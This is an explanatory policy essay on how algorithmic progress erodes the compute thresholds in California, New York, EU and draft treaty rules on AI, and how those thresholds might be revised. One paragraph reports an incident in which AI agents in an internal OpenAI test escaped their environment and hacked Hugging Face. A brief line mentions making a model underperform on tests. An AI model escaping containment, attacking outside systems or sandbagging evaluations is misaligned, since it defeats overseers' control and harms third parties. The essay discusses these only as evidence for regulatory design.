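Cheaper hardware lets more developers reach a compute threshold, but it does not change how capable a model trained with that much compute is. Better algorithms do, because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. A model with the capability that worried lawmakers can then fall below the threshold they chose, a problem called under-inclusion.

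To measure how fast this happens, researchers need a scale that covers several years of models. Individual benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, don't provide one, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their statistical method estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that it can compare two models that never took the same test. They then related the capability score, S, to training compute, F:

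S = k × ln F + b

Capability can be modelled as k × ln(compute) + b, where k measures how much capability rises with more compute and b rises as algorithms improve. The average k was 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each made up of models that share the same methods and data and differ mainly in compute. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

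At sixfold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^25 after

t = ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years,

or about 15 months. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, 15 months before December 2026. On this estimate, a developer can now reach with 10^25 FLOP what took 10^26 when the law was signed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a year before it takes effect. If lawmakers meant its threshold to mark a fixed level of capability, the number will already be about six times too high on the first day.

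The result depends a great deal on the yearly rate, and estimates of the rate vary widely:

| Estimate of the yearly fall in compute needed | Factor | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 | 40 months |
| Earlier central estimate, from 2024 | 3 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, using only LLaMA 3.1 to find k | 20 | 9 months |
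| Ho and colleagues, top of their range | 50 | 7 months |

The range that Ho and colleagues give starts at a factor of one, which would mean no progress. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which they could estimate from only 12 models, four from each of three LLaMA families. The first two families imply a fall of four to five times a year and the third implies 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the third result but had no strong reason to exclude it. All 12 models came from one company, and none was a reasoning model, the type developers train to work through a problem in steps.

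Progress may also have sped up since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models. The index uses the same statistical method as Ho and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for their result, but measurements by the evaluator METR of the length of tasks AI can complete show a smaller acceleration later in 2024.

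A more basic objection is that there may be no single rate. The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that compute needs might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to check. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether savings depend on scale by training transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the older type of network that transformers replaced. They found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. They concluded that the switch to transformers accounted for most of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023, and that small models had improved much more slowly than the usual estimates implied.

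If they are right, the 15-month calculation is more reliable for the first tenfold step below 10^26 than for later ones. The compute needed for a capability could fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP fairly quickly, then take much longer to reach a scale that a small company or a university could afford. Their result also makes the average rate a poor predictor of progress in any particular year, since nobody can predict when the next change as large as the transformer will come.

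### Wider access and a higher frontier

Whether a threshold fails when capabilities become cheaper depends partly on who benefits. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of better compute efficiency: an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets every developer reach a higher level with its existing budget.

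Suppose a leading developer uses 10^26 FLOP on each model and a smaller one uses 10^25. At first, only the leader can build a model with some dangerous capability. Fifteen months later, at the sixfold rate, the smaller developer can build one too. By then the leader, still using 10^26 FLOP, has a model that would have needed 10^27 FLOP at the start. The leader thus discovers each new capability first and has some time to study it before others catch up.

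In this example, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP always covers the leader, but after 15 months it misses the smaller developer's version of X. How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. If X itself is dangerous, for example because it helps people make biological weapons, the smaller developer's model is as dangerous as the leader's was, and the law has stopped working. But if lawmakers mainly want to find out what the most advanced models can do before anyone else has them, the threshold still works as long as those models are also the ones trained with the most compute.

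The European threshold shows how different these two purposes are. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, one that needed 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 needs about 5 × 10^22 three years later. Models as good as the first ones the threshold covered now fall below it. Few people still regard models of that level as a serious danger, so Europe has lost little. It would have lost much more if those early models had been able to help make a weapon.

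The lifetime model for dual-use goods treated R, what a weapons programme needs, as roughly fixed. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of six a year, while the compute a constant budget can buy grows by a factor of only 1.3 a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given capability to a tenth in about 13 months. If both continued for three years, the $139 million run would cost about $290,000. Work by Gundlach and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they would continue at this rate down to such small runs, but even if the compute needed fell by a factor of only three a year, the cost after three years would be a little over $2 million.

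### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. In many cases they used "considerably less", wrote Kaplan (2026), one of the company's founders, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Sam McCandlish, another founder, confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards good results. Until this disclosure, supporters of a 10^26 threshold could reasonably assume that the leading companies were above it.

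Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed this to algorithms, which have dominated recent growth in capability. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, Kaplan also thought that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource for that research, because developers use so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. But the laws count the operations behind one model, so a company can run thousands of experiments without adding to the total for the model it finally sells.

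The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10^26. If they did, the American thresholds still cover those models but miss the next level down, which includes models that were at the frontier when they came out.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York law already require a safety framework and system cards, which report on a model's capabilities and risks. However, neither law requires a report for a model below 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic publishes these documents anyway, but a less careful developer with equally good methods could lawfully publish nothing.

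*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Companies rarely invent evidence for rules that would burden them most, although Anthropic may also want to advertise its efficiency. Most developers keep their training compute figures secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI and Google also have frontier models below 10^26 FLOP.

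Outside estimates had been too high. Nesov, who follows these questions closely, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models began with a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and lowered the estimate after the announcement. If those models were among the ones below 10^26, the guess was at least three times too high. A regulator relying on outside estimates would have thought the law covered models it didn't.

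### Capability that the count misses

In the early 2020s, training compute was a fairly good guide to what a language model could do. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind, pre-training made up 90–99% of that compute when EU officials drafted the AI Act. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. More pre-training improved models predictably enough for lawmakers to base a threshold on it. Since then, developers have added other methods that raise capability by different amounts for the same compute.

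Reinforcement learning has had the most visible effect. OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, probably started from the earlier GPT-4o and added reasoning training that used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. It also worked for longer on each question. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI judged that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

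Anthropic's data support this on a broader measure. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss on OpenAI's published curve, and o3, a later reasoning model, is only slightly better. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch capabilities index, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than any of them but scored only 137. Its extra pretraining made it better at predicting text, but o3's reinforcement learning improved problem-solving more.

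GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but does better on a range of benchmarks. A compute threshold set between the two amounts would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the stronger model.

The laws count reinforcement learning, so this weakness could shrink. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, much faster than compute for pre-training. If reasoning training came to make up most of the total, models that rely on it would again need large totals. However, Anthropic's models stayed below 10^26 even with reinforcement learning included, so this had not happened at the company by the end of 2026.

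Distillation causes a different problem because it moves part of the compute behind a model into another model's total. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its outputs. Most counts include only the student's training. DistilBERT, a small student model from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher's measured performance with about 3% of the compute. The saving may be quite different at the frontier, but large developers now use the method routinely. Meta, for instance, used a larger model called Behemoth to help train its smaller Llama 4 models. Nesov suspects that some of Anthropic's Opus models were distilled partly from Mythos. If so, their totals omit part of the compute that made them capable.

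A model can also benefit from compute used by another model that generates its training data. A stronger model wrote artificial training text for Microsoft's phi-4, using about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training budget. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data, but the American executive order of 2023 did not. Two regulators could therefore calculate different totals for the same model, much as two editions of a test standard give different accuracies for the same machine tool. Neither total would necessarily include compute for the separate models that check and reward answers during reinforcement learning.

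Anyone who downloads an openly available model can add to its abilities while staying far below any compute threshold. Adapting an existing model to a new task usually takes less than 1% of its pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Finally, users can also apply more compute to a model after it is trained. They can let it reason for longer, have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or give it tools such as a web browser and a programming environment. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more compute. The institute had already found in March 2026 that hacking tests with modest compute caps understate what models can do. Users can therefore get more out of a model with compute that the developer never counted,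 much as the buyer of a machine tool can use a laser to make it more accurate after delivery.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that compute thresholds could fail altogether, since a user could raise a model below the threshold to the level of those above it by giving it more compute at run time. But the essay also notes that performance plateaus, so a model of GPT-4's level might not be able to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in run-time compute. The user also has to pay for the extra compute again with every question, which makes this an expensive way to serve millions of customers, although an attacker may need only one good answer.

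Regulators can't easily add run-time compute to the total, because the amount depends on what each user does. Before release, a developer can know how much compute it used to train a model, but not how much its customers will use to run it.

### A first filter or a poor measure of risk

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using compute thresholds despite their weaknesses. They want regulators to use compute as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and don't claim that it measures risk accurately. A developer's obligations for each model would then depend on capability tests and risk assessments. Compute suits this role because it is easy to quantify and developers know it early.

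Pre-training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a piece of text, often a short word). A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 500 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^26, operations. The developer can calculate this before renting any chips, but it can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test.

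*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued in the same year that such thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She reasoned that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a number that lawmakers write into a statute will soon be wrong.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect measure and expect regulators to update the thresholds. Heim also helped describe the access effect, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that progress in hardware and software would erode many rules based on compute. The two sides differ mainly over whether compute thresholds will remain a good enough filter for long enough to be worth having.

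The events of 2026 support Hooker's view of the relationship between compute and capability. A first filter can flag some harmless models, because later tests will clear them, but a dangerous model that it misses won't get those tests. The American threshold misses models that were among the best in the world when Anthropic released them, which is the kind of error a first filter should avoid. Defenders of the thresholds had answered that the most capable models would also be the ones that used the most compute. This is no longer true of the frontier as a whole, though it may still be true of the single best model at any time.

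Heim and Koessler's practical argument has held up better. A developer can still calculate total training compute before pre-training, although reinforcement learning and later training make the final figure less certain than it was in 2024. Verifying the total is harder. Anthropic's disclosure surprised well-informed outsiders, so a regulator would need access to a company's records to know which of its models the law covers.

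*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves. AISI's results show how hard that is, since a model's score depends on how much compute the testers allow it. A legal threshold based on test scores would need rules about test conditions, as the dual-use list does for machine tools. A developer could also find it easier to make a model do worse on a test than to hide a training run that filled a data centre for months.

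The same paper distinguishes thresholds that decide whether a company may release a model from those that decide only whether it has to register and report. A mistake in either direction can be serious with the first kind, but over-inclusion under the second mostly means some extra paperwork. All the AI thresholds now in law are nearer to the second kind, which is an argument for setting them low, though not for 10^26 in particular. The dual-use list differs in an important way, because each unnecessary entry can delay a sale.

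The most widely discussed failure of these laws in 2026 offers little evidence about the compute threshold. In July, during an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. Although California officials said that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, as Pho (2026) recounts in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, OpenAI made it public.

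IT之家 paraphrases McCandlish as blaming the reliance on 10^26 for this gap. Other accounts point to the law's definitions. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to attacks that expose another organisation's confidential information. OpenAI would hardly have needed to ask for either change if the size of the training run had been the only problem. New York's law, too, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack caused neither. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the same incident was reportable in Europe. If California had lowered its threshold but kept the same definitions, the incident would probably still have gone unreported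 there.

Anthropic's disclosure is much stronger evidence, though more against the 10^26 threshold than against compute thresholds in general. McCandlish expected a threshold of 10^25 to bring more Claude models under the law, so that threshold still separates at least some frontier models from the rest. But if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^25 by about March 2028.

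## Revising a compute threshold

If lawmakers want a compute threshold to keep marking the same level of capability, they have to lower it as algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year. A threshold that was right at the start is then too high by a factor of a^t after t years. To keep the error within a factor of d, a new number has to take effect every

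t = ln d / ln a years.

At a rate of sixfold a year, the threshold needs revising about every 4.6 months to stay within a factor of two. On a three-year cycle, it would be 216 times too high by the next revision.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Revision interval to stay within a factor of two | Error after one year | Error after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3 | 27 |
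| 6 | 4.6 months | 6 | 216 |
| 20 | 2.8 months | 20 | 8,000 |

The revision lag makes this worse. If officials review the number every year and need six months to turn the evidence into law, the evidence behind the old number is 18 months old when the next one replaces it. At sixfold a year, the error has by then reached a factor of 15. Officials can reduce the error by choosing a number that will be right halfway through its year in force. If they forecast the rate correctly, the number is never off by more than a factor of about 2.4 in either direction.

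### Europe's power to amend

The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. Under Article 51 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the number as technology develops. A delegated act is a measure the Commission adopts using powers granted by an existing law. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If the threshold may be out of date by at most a factor of two, that leaves the Commission about seven weeks to gather evidence, consult and draft.

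Ordinary legislation can sometimes move almost as fast as a delegated act. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* dates the Commission's proposal to simplify the AI Act to 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026, seven and a half months later. But lawmakers were hurrying to change some duties before those duties took effect in August. A delegated act doesn't need such a deadline or a majority in favour, and nobody can use it to reopen the rest of the law.

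So far the Commission has not used the power. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that a February internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. As of December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, three years after negotiators settled on it. The Act requires an amendment only "when necessary" and sets no date for deciding whether one is needed.

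The Act also doesn't specify whether an amendment should raise or lower the threshold. Both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware are grounds for amending it, but the first is a reason to lower it and the second is more often a reason to raise it. Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass 10^25, a concern that a higher threshold would address. If the Commission wanted to avoid arguing over the direction, it could reasonably say that the two effects partly cancel out.

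### California's yearly report

California's legislature kept the power to update the definitions in SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments replaced that power with a yearly report by the Department of Technology. Under the clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must recommend whether to update three definitions, for example to make sure that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The report goes to the Legislature and is first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

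The department will therefore report within four weeks of Anthropic's disclosure that some of its frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP. Under the clause's wording, that disclosure is a strong reason to recommend a lower threshold. But the recommendation has no legal effect. If legislators acted on it in their 2027 session, an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028, 27 months after the governor signed SB 53. At a sixfold reduction each year, the compute needed for a given capability would have fallen by a factor of 56 over those 27 months. An urgency bill would be faster, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

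The report takes few state resources and requires officials to examine the evidence in public. It fails if legislators ignore it, or if each state waits for the others to act. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) notes that New York rewrote its definition in March 2026 to match California's, that Illinois uses the same one, and that a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives would put it into federal law. Developers benefit from a single definition, but several legislatures must now act to change it.

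### Following the frontier

Lawmakers could also write a rule that adjusts itself. Article 3 of the EU AI Act already does this partly, by defining "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models. A similar rule for compute might cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold relative to the largest model would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, a much steadier number than under a fixed threshold. Regulators would have a predictable workload, and nobody would have to vote on revisions.

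The rule's weakness is that the threshold rises while the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, the ratio between the two grows 30-fold a year. Suppose the largest run today is 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26. In three years the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^28, while a capability that needs 10^26 today would need less than 5 × 10^23. The rule would suit a law meant to give governments an early look at new capabilities, but not one meant to guard against a particular danger.

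A company also could not tell whether the law covered its model without knowing how much compute its largest rival had used, and most developers keep that figure secret. One enormous training run would exempt everyone else's models from the rule.

### Correcting for efficiency

A law that guards against a particular danger needs a threshold that falls. Legislators could fix an initial number and have an agency divide it each year by an official estimate of algorithmic progress, much as tax authorities adjust income bands for inflation. None of the laws now in force does this. The new number could take effect within weeks of the estimate, so the main risk is a wrong estimate. If the law assumes a yearly factor of b and the true factor is a, the threshold is off by (a/b)^t after t years. This table gives the error after three years:

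| True yearly factor | No correction | Law assumes 3 | Law assumes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times too high | 3.4 times too low | 27 times too low |
| 3 | 27 times too high | Correct | 8 times too low |
| 6 | 216 times too high | 8 times too high | Correct |

Assuming threefold progress gives a smaller error than making no correction in all three cases. Assuming sixfold progress gives a larger error than making no correction if progress is only twofold. Since the estimates vary so widely, a cautious correction seems better than either no correction or a large one, and the agency could change it as measurements improve.

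Lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient would burden smaller developers. If a run at the threshold costs $139 million today, a run at the lowered threshold would cost about $18 million after one year of sixfold progress and $2.3 million after two, counting cheaper hardware as well. Universities and small companies would then have to comply. That may be justified for a capability that helps people make biological weapons, but not for one that turns out to be harmless. Europe would gain very little by lowering its threshold to 5 × 10^22 FLOP to keep covering the capabilities of 2023. An automatic correction therefore needs a way to stop, so somebody has to decide which capability the threshold is meant to track.

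### Testing the models above the threshold

Capability tests address the danger more directly than compute thresholds do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Since nobody can test a model before it exists, most proposals keep compute as a first filter and use tests to decide what happens to models above the threshold.

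Anthropic (2026) proposed a system of this kind in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published that June. Developers would test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that the rules would cover models above 10^25 FLOP, outside evaluators would examine the models, and the government could block a release.

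An agency can update its tests much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but good tests are expensive and soon become too easy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured in skilled human working time, doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours on the paper's newer tasks. At that rate, if evaluators added tasks twice that long, models would catch up within about four months. Evaluators also have to pay skilled people to work on each new task for days to calibrate it. If an agency took a year to approve a set of tests, they might be useless by the time it published them.

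Testers also need to agree on methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI governance proposal for detailing how federal rules would override state ones while leaving measurement methods and threshold definitions vague. Companies can easily agree to a threshold when its definition is vague.

Another possible measure is pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A limit on loss would account for better pretraining algorithms, which lower the loss a developer reaches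 with a given amount of compute, but not for what reinforcement learning adds. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, since some text is easier to predict.

### Revenue and spending

A law can also set a threshold based on the developer's size, as California and New York do with their $500 million revenue test. Anthropic earlier proposed thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier ai models*. The company's 2026 framework combines a threshold of 10^25 FLOP with either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research and development spending.

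These figures are easy to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. Algorithmic progress also affects them much less. A developer that learns to train a model with a sixth of the compute usually spends the savings on more research, and a spending test includes all the experiments that a FLOP total leaves out. Legislators need to adjust the amounts only every few years.

New York's original bill covered a model only if its training compute cost more than $100 million. At the example prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million, but falling hardware prices would bring that below $100 million in about 15 months. The law would then have excluded models above its own compute threshold. Legislators removed the cost floor in the March 2026 amendments, along with a provision on distilled models that had addressed one of the gaps in the compute count.

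A revenue test misses a small developer with a dangerous model. Used alone, it also misses a well-funded company that has nothing to sell yet, which is a good reason to add a spending test. The compute condition is still needed because a company's size doesn't measure risk, and one with $2 billion in revenue may train only harmless models.

Combining the two conditions could also address some of the criticism of lower compute thresholds. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the 10^25 FLOP threshold in a draft federal bill he attributes to Anthropic "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He repeated the warning in November, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his claim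 that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. He is probably right about a threshold based on compute alone, because a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about $14 million. But if the bill has the same size test as Anthropic's framework, a start-up below both dollar limits would be exempt however much compute it used.

### Treaties with adjustable limits

Some draft international agreements go further and would let a technical body change the limit almost at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these drafts. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs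 between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

The head of the treaty's technical body could change these limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and each would have a veto. This is far quicker than getting 48 governments to agree, but either country could restore the old limit by withholding its approval. The treaty could instead keep a lower limit in force until both countries rejected it, but governments might then refuse to sign.

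*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a slower process, in which the parties to a treaty would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. At sixfold a year, the threshold would drift by well over a factor of two between annual meetings, even if every meeting agreed on a new number.

Scher and colleagues set the limit in their ban below the compute used for some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP). They assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 15 months, or after about nine months at the sixfold rate. They therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well. If those restrictions worked, *a* in the formula would fall towards one and the threshold would rarely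 need revising. But the restrictions would have serious drawbacks, because governments would have to monitor what thousands of researchers work on and could not recall a method that leaked.

Efficiency gains also undermine the draft's way of enforcing the limit. The draft lets people own the equivalent of as many as 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. At half their rated speed, 16 chips would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. If efficiency tripled every year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in a little over five months. If it increased sixfold every year, they could do so in six weeks. Governments would have to keep reducing the number of chips a person could own unmonitored, until the rule covered ordinary computers.

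backslashN drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure. Some plans for international agreements would let developers publish their algorithms, on the assumption that governments were watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous much sooner than those plans expected.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers building the restriction into the hardware, so that only authorised users could run very large clusters. Officials would have to update the chips as well as the treaty whenever they lowered the limit. As with motor drives capped at 599 hertz, the control would also fail if someone found a way to remove the restriction.

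### Testing the nuclear comparison

The dual-use list controls goods that cross a border, where customs officers can inspect them. A compute threshold applies to an activity that may never leave one building, so a regulator has to inspect the developer's records to find out how much compute went into a model. The regulator's task is easier in one respect, because a reporting law, unlike export licensing, doesn't depend on limited supply. If a hundred developers in California pass the threshold, each still has to report. Wider supply, which made oscilloscopes hard to control, is therefore no reason to drop a reporting threshold, though it may be a reason to shorten the reports.

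Treaties are closer to export control because governments would enforce them by tracking AI chips, which are physical goods made by a few manufacturers. The abandoned American rule was also closer to export control because it would have required a licence to export a model's parameters.

The two systems differ more in how fast the underlying technical requirements change. A centrifuge still has to spin about as fast as it did in 1992 to separate uranium well. Nuclear requirements can change somewhat, since a programme can substitute materials or adopt a wider rotor, but the list's maximum rotor diameter rose by only about 60% in three decades. In AI, the compute needed for a capability may fall by more than that in four months.

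The lifetime model can include this. Let R be the compute that a dangerous capability needs and C the compute that ordinary developers can afford. If C grows by a factor of g each year and R falls by a factor of a, the longest that any fixed threshold can separate them is

t = ln(R/C) / (ln g + ln a) years.

Suppose a capability needs ten times as much compute as ordinary developers can afford, and cheaper hardware lets them buy 1.3 times as much each year. If the compute needed, R, stays fixed, as it does for nuclear goods, a threshold could last almost nine years. If R falls sixfold a year, the threshold could last 13 months. After that, no number separates dangerous models from ordinary ones, and revising the threshold more often doesn't help. American officials faced a slower version of this problem with computer exports, as better programs reduced the computing power that military work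 required.

The third difference is political. When an outdated limit delays exporters' sales, they ask governments to relax it. The United States repeatedly raised its computer limit under this pressure. An AI threshold that has become too high causes no delays or complaints. Developers below it have no reason to draw attention to themselves, since lowering it would impose duties on them for the first time. Sacks is speaking for these developers. Anthropic's support for a lower threshold is unusual, and a regulator cannot count on other developers to volunteer evidence against their own interests.

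This contrast is weaker for the nuclear list than for computers. When members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group changed a number, they usually widened the control, as they did for maraging steel. But those changes affected a few specialised manufacturers, and weapons experts in member governments had their own reasons to propose them. AI regulators would need similar experts of their own. Growing budgets also take more developers past a fixed threshold each year, which creates pressure to raise it.

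### Practices worth copying

A law that counts operations should name a method for counting them, as the dual-use list does for machine-tool accuracy. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that people disagree about whether to include training after the first stage and the compute that users apply later. For numbers of different lengths, Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. If a 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations counts as 1.2 × 10^24, which is over their limit. The same number of 8-bit operations still counts as 6 × 10^23, so a developer can't lower the count by using shorter numbers. The list's experience with machine tools also suggests that whoever updates the method should recalculate the threshold at the same time.

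Makers of machine tools just outside the accuracy limit have to reaffirm their figures every 18 months. A compute law could have a similar band below its threshold, in which developers would report only the compute they used and their main test results. The band has to be at least as wide as the drift between reviews. If progress is sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need a band starting at about 1.7 × 10^25 with yearly reviews, or about 7 × 10^24 with reviews every 18 months. With such a band, regulators would have learned of frontier models below 10^26 from developers' reports instead of waiting for one company to disclose them voluntarily.

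Experts should also review the number on a fixed date, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group has never required for its own list. California has set a review date but gives the reviewers no power to change the threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold but doesn't have to review it by any particular date. A law could combine a fixed date with the power to make changes by having an expert body propose a number every six months, which would take effect unless the legislature objected within a set time. At sixfold a year, the threshold would drift by a factor of about 2.4 between reviews, plus whatever the objection period added. Developers would need some protection from sudden changes, perhaps a rule that a new number applies only to training runs that begin after it is published.

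Finally, regulators need a way to cover models that the threshold misses. Export controls use catch-all rules to cover unlisted goods. The EU's equivalent is the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. Like catch-all rules, this power works only if somebody knows enough to flag a model, and the Commission made work on the criteria a low priority for 2026. California and New York have no such power, so a model below 10^26 FLOP stays outside their frontier rules even if tests show that it is dangerous.
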